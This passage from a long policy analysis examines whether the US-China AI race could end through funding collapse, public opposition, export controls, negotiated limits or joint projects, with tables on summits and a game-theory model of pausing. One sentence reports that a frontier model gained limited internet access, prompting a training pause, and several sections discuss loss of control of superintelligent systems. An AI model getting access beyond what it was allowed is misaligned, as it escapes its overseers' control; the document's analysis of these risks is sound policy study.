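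A shortage of money could end the rivalry only if investors in both countries lost faith in AI for years and neither government was willing to fund it instead. Japanese chipmakers gained ground by investing through recessions, and a government that kept funding AI through a crash might hope to do the same.

### The public refuses

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states sided against the data centre industry on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026) gives a different count, with voters approving about 38 of 44 restrictions in unofficial returns. Anger over electricity bills and pollution motivated many of the votes, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

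More than half the data centre measures were in Ohio. Five communities there banned data centres outright, and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Wisconsin, one community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. The industry's one success came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

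The opposition extends well beyond these towns. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In another survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months and included 54 percent of Republicans.

Local votes alone would not delay much construction. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) examined about 20 gigawatts of planned data centre capacity in places with local restrictions and estimated that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permits until the restrictions expired. About three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest state markets in 2027 was already under construction.

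State governments can do more damage to plans for 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, most of it at sites where construction hasn't begun. Texas accounts for almost 30 percent of the total, and in September its environmental agency stopped issuing permits. Oregon has frozen some permits until July 2027.

The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* reports that the winning or leading candidate for governor in 12 states, including Texas, had called for a pause in data centre development. The Texas candidate, Gina Hinojosa, wants to halt approvals until the legislature protects household bills, gives communities a say and ends tax breaks for data centres. Barkin and colleagues estimate that waiting for new rules to take effect could extend the freeze to nearly a year. Linford cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans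 could affect 45 percent of planned American capacity. That figure covers projects exposed to the bans, many of which may never be delayed.

Developers can also build abroad. A data centre doesn't have to be near the people who use its models, and moving it would resolve most of the complaints about bills, water and noise. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to attract American firms, and the Gulf already has $153 billion of data centre projects planned, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026) suggests the industry may also look to Latin America.

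Trump wants to prevent such a move. On November 20 he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. If he imposed the tax while the states kept refusing permits, companies would have nowhere to build some of their projects, and the tax would slow the US in a competition he is trying to win.

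Public opposition helped to stop the American supersonic airliner because Congress was paying for it and could cancel the whole project. A town that rejects a data centre only makes its owner look for another site. Public opposition could end the AI competition only if voters turned against frontier AI itself, both in most large American states and in the countries that might host the data centres instead. China, where towns hold no comparable votes, would also have to slow down.

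### If only one side slows

Falling prices and a plateau would affect developers in both countries. A financial crash could also affect both, but would probably hurt the United States more, because its frontier developers spend much more private money. Of the two countries, only the United States has so far had a problem with opposition to data centres.

The American lead would not last long if American developers stopped completely. At the recent rate of progress, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would close their 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index in about seven months. If American progress instead fell to half that rate while open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, closing the gap would take about 14 months. Both estimates are probably too low, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

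A delay in building data centres would have a much weaker effect than a complete stop. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the American share of new chips fell by half and China's stayed the same, the United States would still receive more than three times as many as China. Year-long permit freezes would therefore reduce the American advantage, but China would need a much larger supply of chips to take the lead.

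Fear of losing the lead may be enough to end a one-sided slowdown early. Trump announced his tax idea less than three weeks after the ballot measures and justified it by pointing to China. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that in September he had told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". As long as American leaders believe that, they are likely to treat lost investment or blocked construction as a reason to spend more.

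## Could one side drop out of the AI competition?

American leaders who believe that the first country to reach superintelligence wins could try to stop China from competing instead of outspending it. If that worked, the rivalry would end in a collapse. The United States has been trying to take away China's means of competing since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models.

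### How the chip controls work

Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. One aim, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, since Chinese factories could otherwise use it to replace the missing imports.

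The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the department stopped considering connection speed, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. Some later changes tightened the rules and others loosened them.

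| Date | What changed | For Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Chips with slower connections and more equipment came under the controls | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Another 140 companies went on the restricted list | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule laid out worldwide licensing for chips and controls on some models | Tighter |
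| May 2025 | The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Nvidia could apply to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres came under the controls | Tighter |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a clear long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The biggest concession was allowing sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its newest. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. In the month these licences became available, the House of Representatives voted to restrict Chinese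 access to American chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington was sending "mixed signals" about its goals. Rendall and colleagues count the H200 sales as evidence that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

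Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the controls did not clearly cover chips used remotely. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, says the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A bill the House passed in January 2026 would let the Commerce Department extend its controls to remote use that could seriously threaten national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

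The department's own rule, in force since November 19, restricts the export of chips rather than the rental of computing power. Exporters in any country need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. INF Tech's Blackwell chips would total about seven times the threshold.

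Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked data centres, because the department counts them together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The department also suspects that advanced chips reach China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule requires licences for chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies. The department's export control bureau says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

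### What the controls have achieved

Nobody can measure the effect of the controls directly, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without them. Some of the American advantage in computing power would exist anyway, since American companies have far more money and Beijing has discouraged purchases of certain Nvidia chips. But when Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese customers spent more on them in one quarter than Z.ai has ever raised, which suggests that the controls had been limiting purchases.

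The effect on Chinese models is less clear. The best ones have stayed only months behind the best American ones, despite their developers having much less computing power. Distillation and rented chips probably helped them keep up. The November rule and American companies' defences against distillation now threaten both, so 2027 should be a better test of the controls than the last four years. Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot may be an early sign, although the report of them relies on unnamed sources.

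The controls have also given China a reason to build its own chips, much as the 2015 restrictions on Intel processors did for its supercomputers. LineShine and Meituan's model both rely on Chinese chips, but neither shows that China can make enough advanced chips to replace those it can't import. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. The Soviet case gives his view some support, because the Soviets came to depend on Western designs after Washington relaxed its embargo.

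### China's restrictions

China has put pressure on American supply chains in return. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts, and in October it announced much wider controls. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the wider controls for a year. MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal* reports that the United States delayed its Affiliates Rule for about as long. That rule would have extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the restricted list. China had shown that it could put enough pressure on the United States to make Washington bargain over its export restrictions.

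On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on overseas computers but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These controls would hardly slow American developers, who are ahead. They would matter more if Chinese developers took the lead and Beijing wanted to keep their best work at home.

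### The argument for a decisive lead

Chip controls might keep China behind for years without ending the contest, because a country that is behind can keep trying. Some Americans think a large enough lead in AI would end it for good. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes this passage as the clearest statement of the view. Also in 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union dissolved.

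Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before criticising it. Its first premises are that AI able to do nearly all human work, including research, is possible soon, and that whoever controls many such systems will advance so quickly in science and industry that they can overpower everyone else. The other premises are that an authoritarian state might keep that power for ever, and that China is seeking it or will. If all of this is true, the United States has to get it first and has good reason to slow China down in the meantime.

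Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead could make AI safer. A country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead and use the time for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This is the most attractive version of the argument, because a country with a rival close behind has no time to spare.

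### How long a lead would last

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive lead only under two conditions. The owner's military power would have to rise very suddenly, since other countries could otherwise catch up or intervene. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear weapons, for example by finding a rival's missile submarines before they could fire. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

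Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would give a country a decisive lead. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of ability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To gain a decisive lead, a country would have to stay many levels ahead while its rival copied or stole its models. In 2025, the leading AI companies generally had security at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would reliably keep out the best-resourced government hackers. Manufacturing could also limit the value of a lead, because armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons as well as good designs.

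The usual answer is that AI could begin improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months would become enormous before anyone could steal the technology. This is more plausible than it was when these critics wrote, because AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building new ones. But developers would also find it hardest to keep control of AI when it was improving this quickly.

### What the losing side might do

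A government that expects to lose everything may not wait for that to happen. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the country in front. Its lead will shrink if its rival can steal its work, but a rival that can't may see attacking data centres or chip factories as the only way left to prevent defeat. The rival could use hackers or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited.

They see three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the leader has no need to race. The leader might try to hide its progress, but this is unlikely to work because the project needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spend on safety.

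Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a losing state would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States would lightly bomb a nuclear power for running computers. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. The Commerce Department now calls restricted AI chips "super intelligence" chips. That may be only a slogan, but Chinese officials could reasonably take it as a statement of intent.

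Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that rival countries keep the peace by deterring each other from building superintelligence, with each ready to sabotage the other's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay progress but would not stop it, because better methods will eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. If projects became well protected against hackers, countries could threaten them only with missiles, and one side could fire by mistake.

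### An experiment on falling behind

A losing country could also skip safety work to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using online volunteers playing in pairs. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company and chose each round between safe development, which advanced it one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it a step and a half. Two safe players earned one unit each and two unsafe players earned two. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

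Winners, but not losers, could still lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

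The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first choices out of the model. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, those who were ahead seem, if anything, to have been more likely to choose it again.

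People in a laboratory game copied a rival's risky behaviour even when it could cost them their winnings, but the game can't show what a government would do if it feared for its survival. The players had a few pounds at stake, couldn't make agreements, and never faced an accident that harmed both sides. Their choices also affected one another from round to round, so even the imitation result is a correlation and doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the next.

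### Losing control after winning

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system, but they argue that anyone who believes in a decisive lead should worry more than others about losing control. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower the country that built it. The lead would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave its own developers little time to respond too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

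If the system did obey its owners, a small group would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and other Americans as over China. Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead to work on safety, because it assumes the government would want to. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

A government could understand the danger of losing control of superintelligence and still race to build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. Because they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would go ahead. The danger of losing control would stop them only if they trusted China to hold back too. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman look to mutual restraint, as do Roussel,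 Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*.

### If the leader stops

The United States could also be the side that drops out. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A company can also stop on its own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The short pause did OpenAI little harm, but a long one would have let Anthropic and Google take its customers.

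If a court or Congress stopped all the American developers, Chinese ones would probably reach the frontier within a year or so. They might then feel less need to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that refrains from racing makes its rivals much less likely to race, partly because its racing would convince them that they have to. This is plausible for the Chinese government, which has not organised a crash programme, but less so for the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, who want to build AGI for their own reasons.

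If the American government stopped, it could still reduce the danger from those who continued. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks meant to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. But sharing a method does not make the other side use it, and the least careful developer could still cause a disaster for everyone.

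### When dropping out could last

The Soviet exit from computing lasted because the state that paid for the work disappeared. China's government faces no such collapse, and export controls alone are unlikely to keep China out of the AI competition. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, the United States would have to restrict weaker and weaker chips to achieve the same effect. It would also have to watch for new competitors, since in most of the earlier rivalries another country eventually took the loser's place.

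The country that dropped out would also have to feel safe. It might accept a rival's better models if it still had a reliable nuclear deterrent and could buy or copy most of what it needed. But in that case the rival's lead wouldn't be decisive. A decisive lead would give the losing country a strong reason to return to the race or attack, so advocates of denial can't count on a decisive victory that also ends the competition quietly.

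Even if China dropped out peacefully, AI development would not be safe unless American developers slowed down too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for the same customers and investors, and each would have reason to release its next model before the others. The US government would have to make them spend the extra time gained from China's exit on safety, and companies could no longer cite China as a reason to refuse.

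The most stable kind of dropout would be a partial one, in which China stopped trying to match the best American models and concentrated on using good ones throughout its economy. Its AI+ Initiative already promotes such use. Chinese leaders could accept this arrangement as long as they believed that nobody would use the American lead against them. That is harder to believe when American policy documents describe the goal as dominance.

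## Could the United States and China agree on limits or joint work?

If the Chinese government settled for second place, it would want some assurance about how Americans meant to use their lead. The two countries could give such assurances only by negotiating, which they began doing in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

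### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Beijing summit produced a promise of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) described the strategic competition as unchanged, while Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

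On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

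The incident channel could be useful. If an AI agent running in one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. But Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other.

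The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a second understanding, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese accounts come from the state news agency Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) for September and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) for November.

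| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: talks | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI |
| September: incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| September: wording | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua still wrote "AI" |
| November: safety | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | More coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
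| November: military decisions | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |

China's silence about military decisions does not mean it denies the new understanding, and Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new understanding is vague even in Bessent's version, which refers in a single sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". An air-defence battery that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break a rule about any military decision, but might not break one about major actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

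The United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the limits took effect on the day the presidents met. Bessent saw no contradiction between the limits and the talks. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and have accepted one principle of military conduct, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds.

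### A trade settlement

The two governments have already set up a Board of Trade to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The board first met by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. The governments announced no final tariff cuts in Shenzhen, so those cuts and the future of the truce are left for Miami.

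The board covers only "nonsensitive" goods, such as farm products and holiday decorations, so it excludes advanced chips. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides may want to begin with something easy, to show results and build trust. That is a sensible way to start, but agreements on such goods will not settle a dispute about superintelligence.

A trade settlement that affected AI would probably exchange chips for rare earths. For example, Washington could let China buy chips one generation behind the best, and Beijing could guarantee monthly shipments of the metals American factories need. The two countries have tried part of this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to effectively end all controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. Ten months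 later, the September fact sheet still described efforts to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

What the United States offers in the exchange may also matter less to China than it once did. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, because China wants to develop its own. His account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, but Beijing has clearly tried to reduce its dependence on American chips.

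A chip allowance would give both governments something to lose, as the suspended tariffs did in the aircraft dispute. It would not slow the development of AI. Chinese companies would have more computing power, which Washington has been trying to prevent, and American companies would have a more secure supply of materials, so both could compete harder.

### A joint project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that countries build the most advanced AI together in a single international laboratory and forbid such work everywhere else. Nobody would need to hurry, because there would be no rival to beat. But the members would still have to check that nobody was secretly building a second laboratory, so a joint project of this kind depends on verified limits.

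The space station partnership survived a war largely because neither half of the station works well alone, but an AI model is much easier to take away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A partner that copied the file could leave with the whole project. The partners could keep the model on guarded servers in a third country and require both governments' approval to use it, but each would have to trust the guards.

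The United States and China also have little reason to combine their resources now. The United States had the money to work with Russia on a space station in 1993, when Russia already had one of its own. In AI, the United States has most of the world's chips, the leading models and plenty of investors, so Chinese engineers and electricity would be useful but not essential. President Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing failed when the United States and the Soviet Union both thought they might win alone, and many American and Chinese developers now think the same about AI.

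China and the United States share one very large technical project, the ITER fusion reactor in France. They are building it with Russia, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India, and most members contribute parts as well as money. The idea goes back to the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the partners signed their agreement in 2006, and research is not due to start until 2034. Governments can tolerate that pace because no country expects to benefit from fusion soon, but they are unlikely to accept it for AI, where developers release better models every few months.

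Smaller projects have better prospects. As with the Apollo-Soyuz docking system, the two countries could share a standard and do the work separately. AI researchers could agree on tests for dangerous abilities and a standard form for reporting accidents, and each country could test its own models without handing them over to the other. Even this carries some risk, because a good test for hacking skill also helps a developer train a model that is better at hacking.

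### The missile treaties of 1972

Adversaries have limited a dangerous technology before. In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 of these launchers on land, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600.

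Neither country allowed inspectors in, so they relied on satellites, which could photograph missile silos, submarines under construction and the enormous radars that missile defence required. All of these took years to build and were hard to hide. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its forces from them, and a joint commission discussed anything suspicious.

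But satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, so the negotiators limited launchers, which they could count, but not warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles, and the number of warheads grew by thousands during the 1970s while the number of launchers changed much less.

Both governments still gained. If one had built a defence that could stop most missiles, the other would have built more missiles to get through it, and both would have spent heavily without becoming safer. The freeze on launchers helped the United States because the Soviet Union was adding them quickly and the United States had stopped. The United States also kept its advantages in warheads and bombers, which the freeze did not cover. The Soviet Union kept its larger number of launchers and gained recognition as an equal.

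The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and the Senate never approved its successor. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. In Shenzhen, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control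 talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

China could make the same objection to limits on AI. If both countries froze their computing power at present levels, the United States would keep several times as much as China. If they accepted the same ceiling, the United States would have to give up most of its advantage. In 1972, negotiators could balance the Soviet advantage in launchers against the American advantage in warheads, but China has no comparable advantage in computing power to offer.

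### What inspectors could check in AI

A satellite can find a large AI data centre almost as easily as a missile silo. These sites need substations, power lines and cooling equipment, and most take a year or more to build. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H200 chips need roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The 760 or so H200s that would reach the threshold in the new American export rule need only about 1 megawatt, which a hospital might use. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but not a limit nearly as low as the export rule's threshold.

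Inspectors could also count chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so a registry could track each chip by serial number from the factory to a data centre, where inspectors would check that it was still there. Chips that companies have already sold or smuggled would be harder to trace. Inspectors would need access to factories in China, because a registry that covered only foreign chips would miss more of China's computing power every year.

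Inspectors who have located a developer's chips must still find out what the chips are being used for. Electricity meters can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that the developer keep a record of the data and settings used. Inspectors would later pick two snapshots and rerun the recorded training steps between them to check that the earlier one turns into the later one. A developer that had hidden a training run would have snapshots that could not be reproduced from its records.

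Both countries would have to trust the software that saves the snapshots. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained back doors, so Beijing would probably not accept a monitoring system that Americans had designed alone. Inspectors would also have to see enough to catch cheating without learning commercial or military secrets.

Some uses of computing would remain very hard to check. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into running the model, which looks like ordinary use from outside. A government could also steal a finished model and run it at a site too small to notice. Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a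 given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a limit would have to fall by almost two-thirds a year just to stay equally strict.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be harder still to verify. Inspectors cannot tell by examining a weapon whether a human has to approve its use, since a software update can remove that step overnight. Even when approval is required, an officer who approves every recommendation within a second is not really making the decision.

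### When restraint pays

Even a limit that inspectors could check would last only if both governments preferred keeping it to breaking it. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when both would. In their model, two countries want superintelligence, and each chooses whether to race or to pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, which slows a country down. One country still wins eventually, and it wins safely if it paused. If it raced, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of the system, which harms both countries equally.

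A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is at its maximum of 1, the loser gets nothing. If anyone loses control, both countries lose *C*. A *C* of 3 means that a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

Suppose the countries are equally capable. If both race or neither does, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance depends on how much it gains from speed and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, the racing country's chance rises to about 82 percent.

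With *C* at 3 and *W* at 1, a country whose rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.50 if it also pauses. If it races, it has an 82 percent chance of winning, and a win is worth 0.85 − (0.15 × 3), or 0.40, on average. The expected payoff from racing is 0.82 × 0.40, or about 0.33, so the country does better by pausing.

If the rival races, racing becomes the better choice, though both options have a negative expected payoff. A country that pauses has an 18 percent chance of a safe win and an 82 percent chance of losing to a rival that may cause a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.18 − (0.82 × 0.45), or about −0.19, compared with about −0.03 if it also races. The table applies the same formulas to other values of *C*.

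| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race although both would be better off pausing. Below 1.59, each would cheat on an agreement to pause if it could. Between 1.59 and 8.86, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses, so an agreement can last as long as each side trusts the other. Verification would help most in this range. Above 8.86, a country does better to pause even if its rival races, so neither would need a treaty.

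The thresholds depend heavily on what governments believe about the prize and the danger:

| Assumption | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| The loser keeps some of the benefit (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 | 2.93 | 5.16 |

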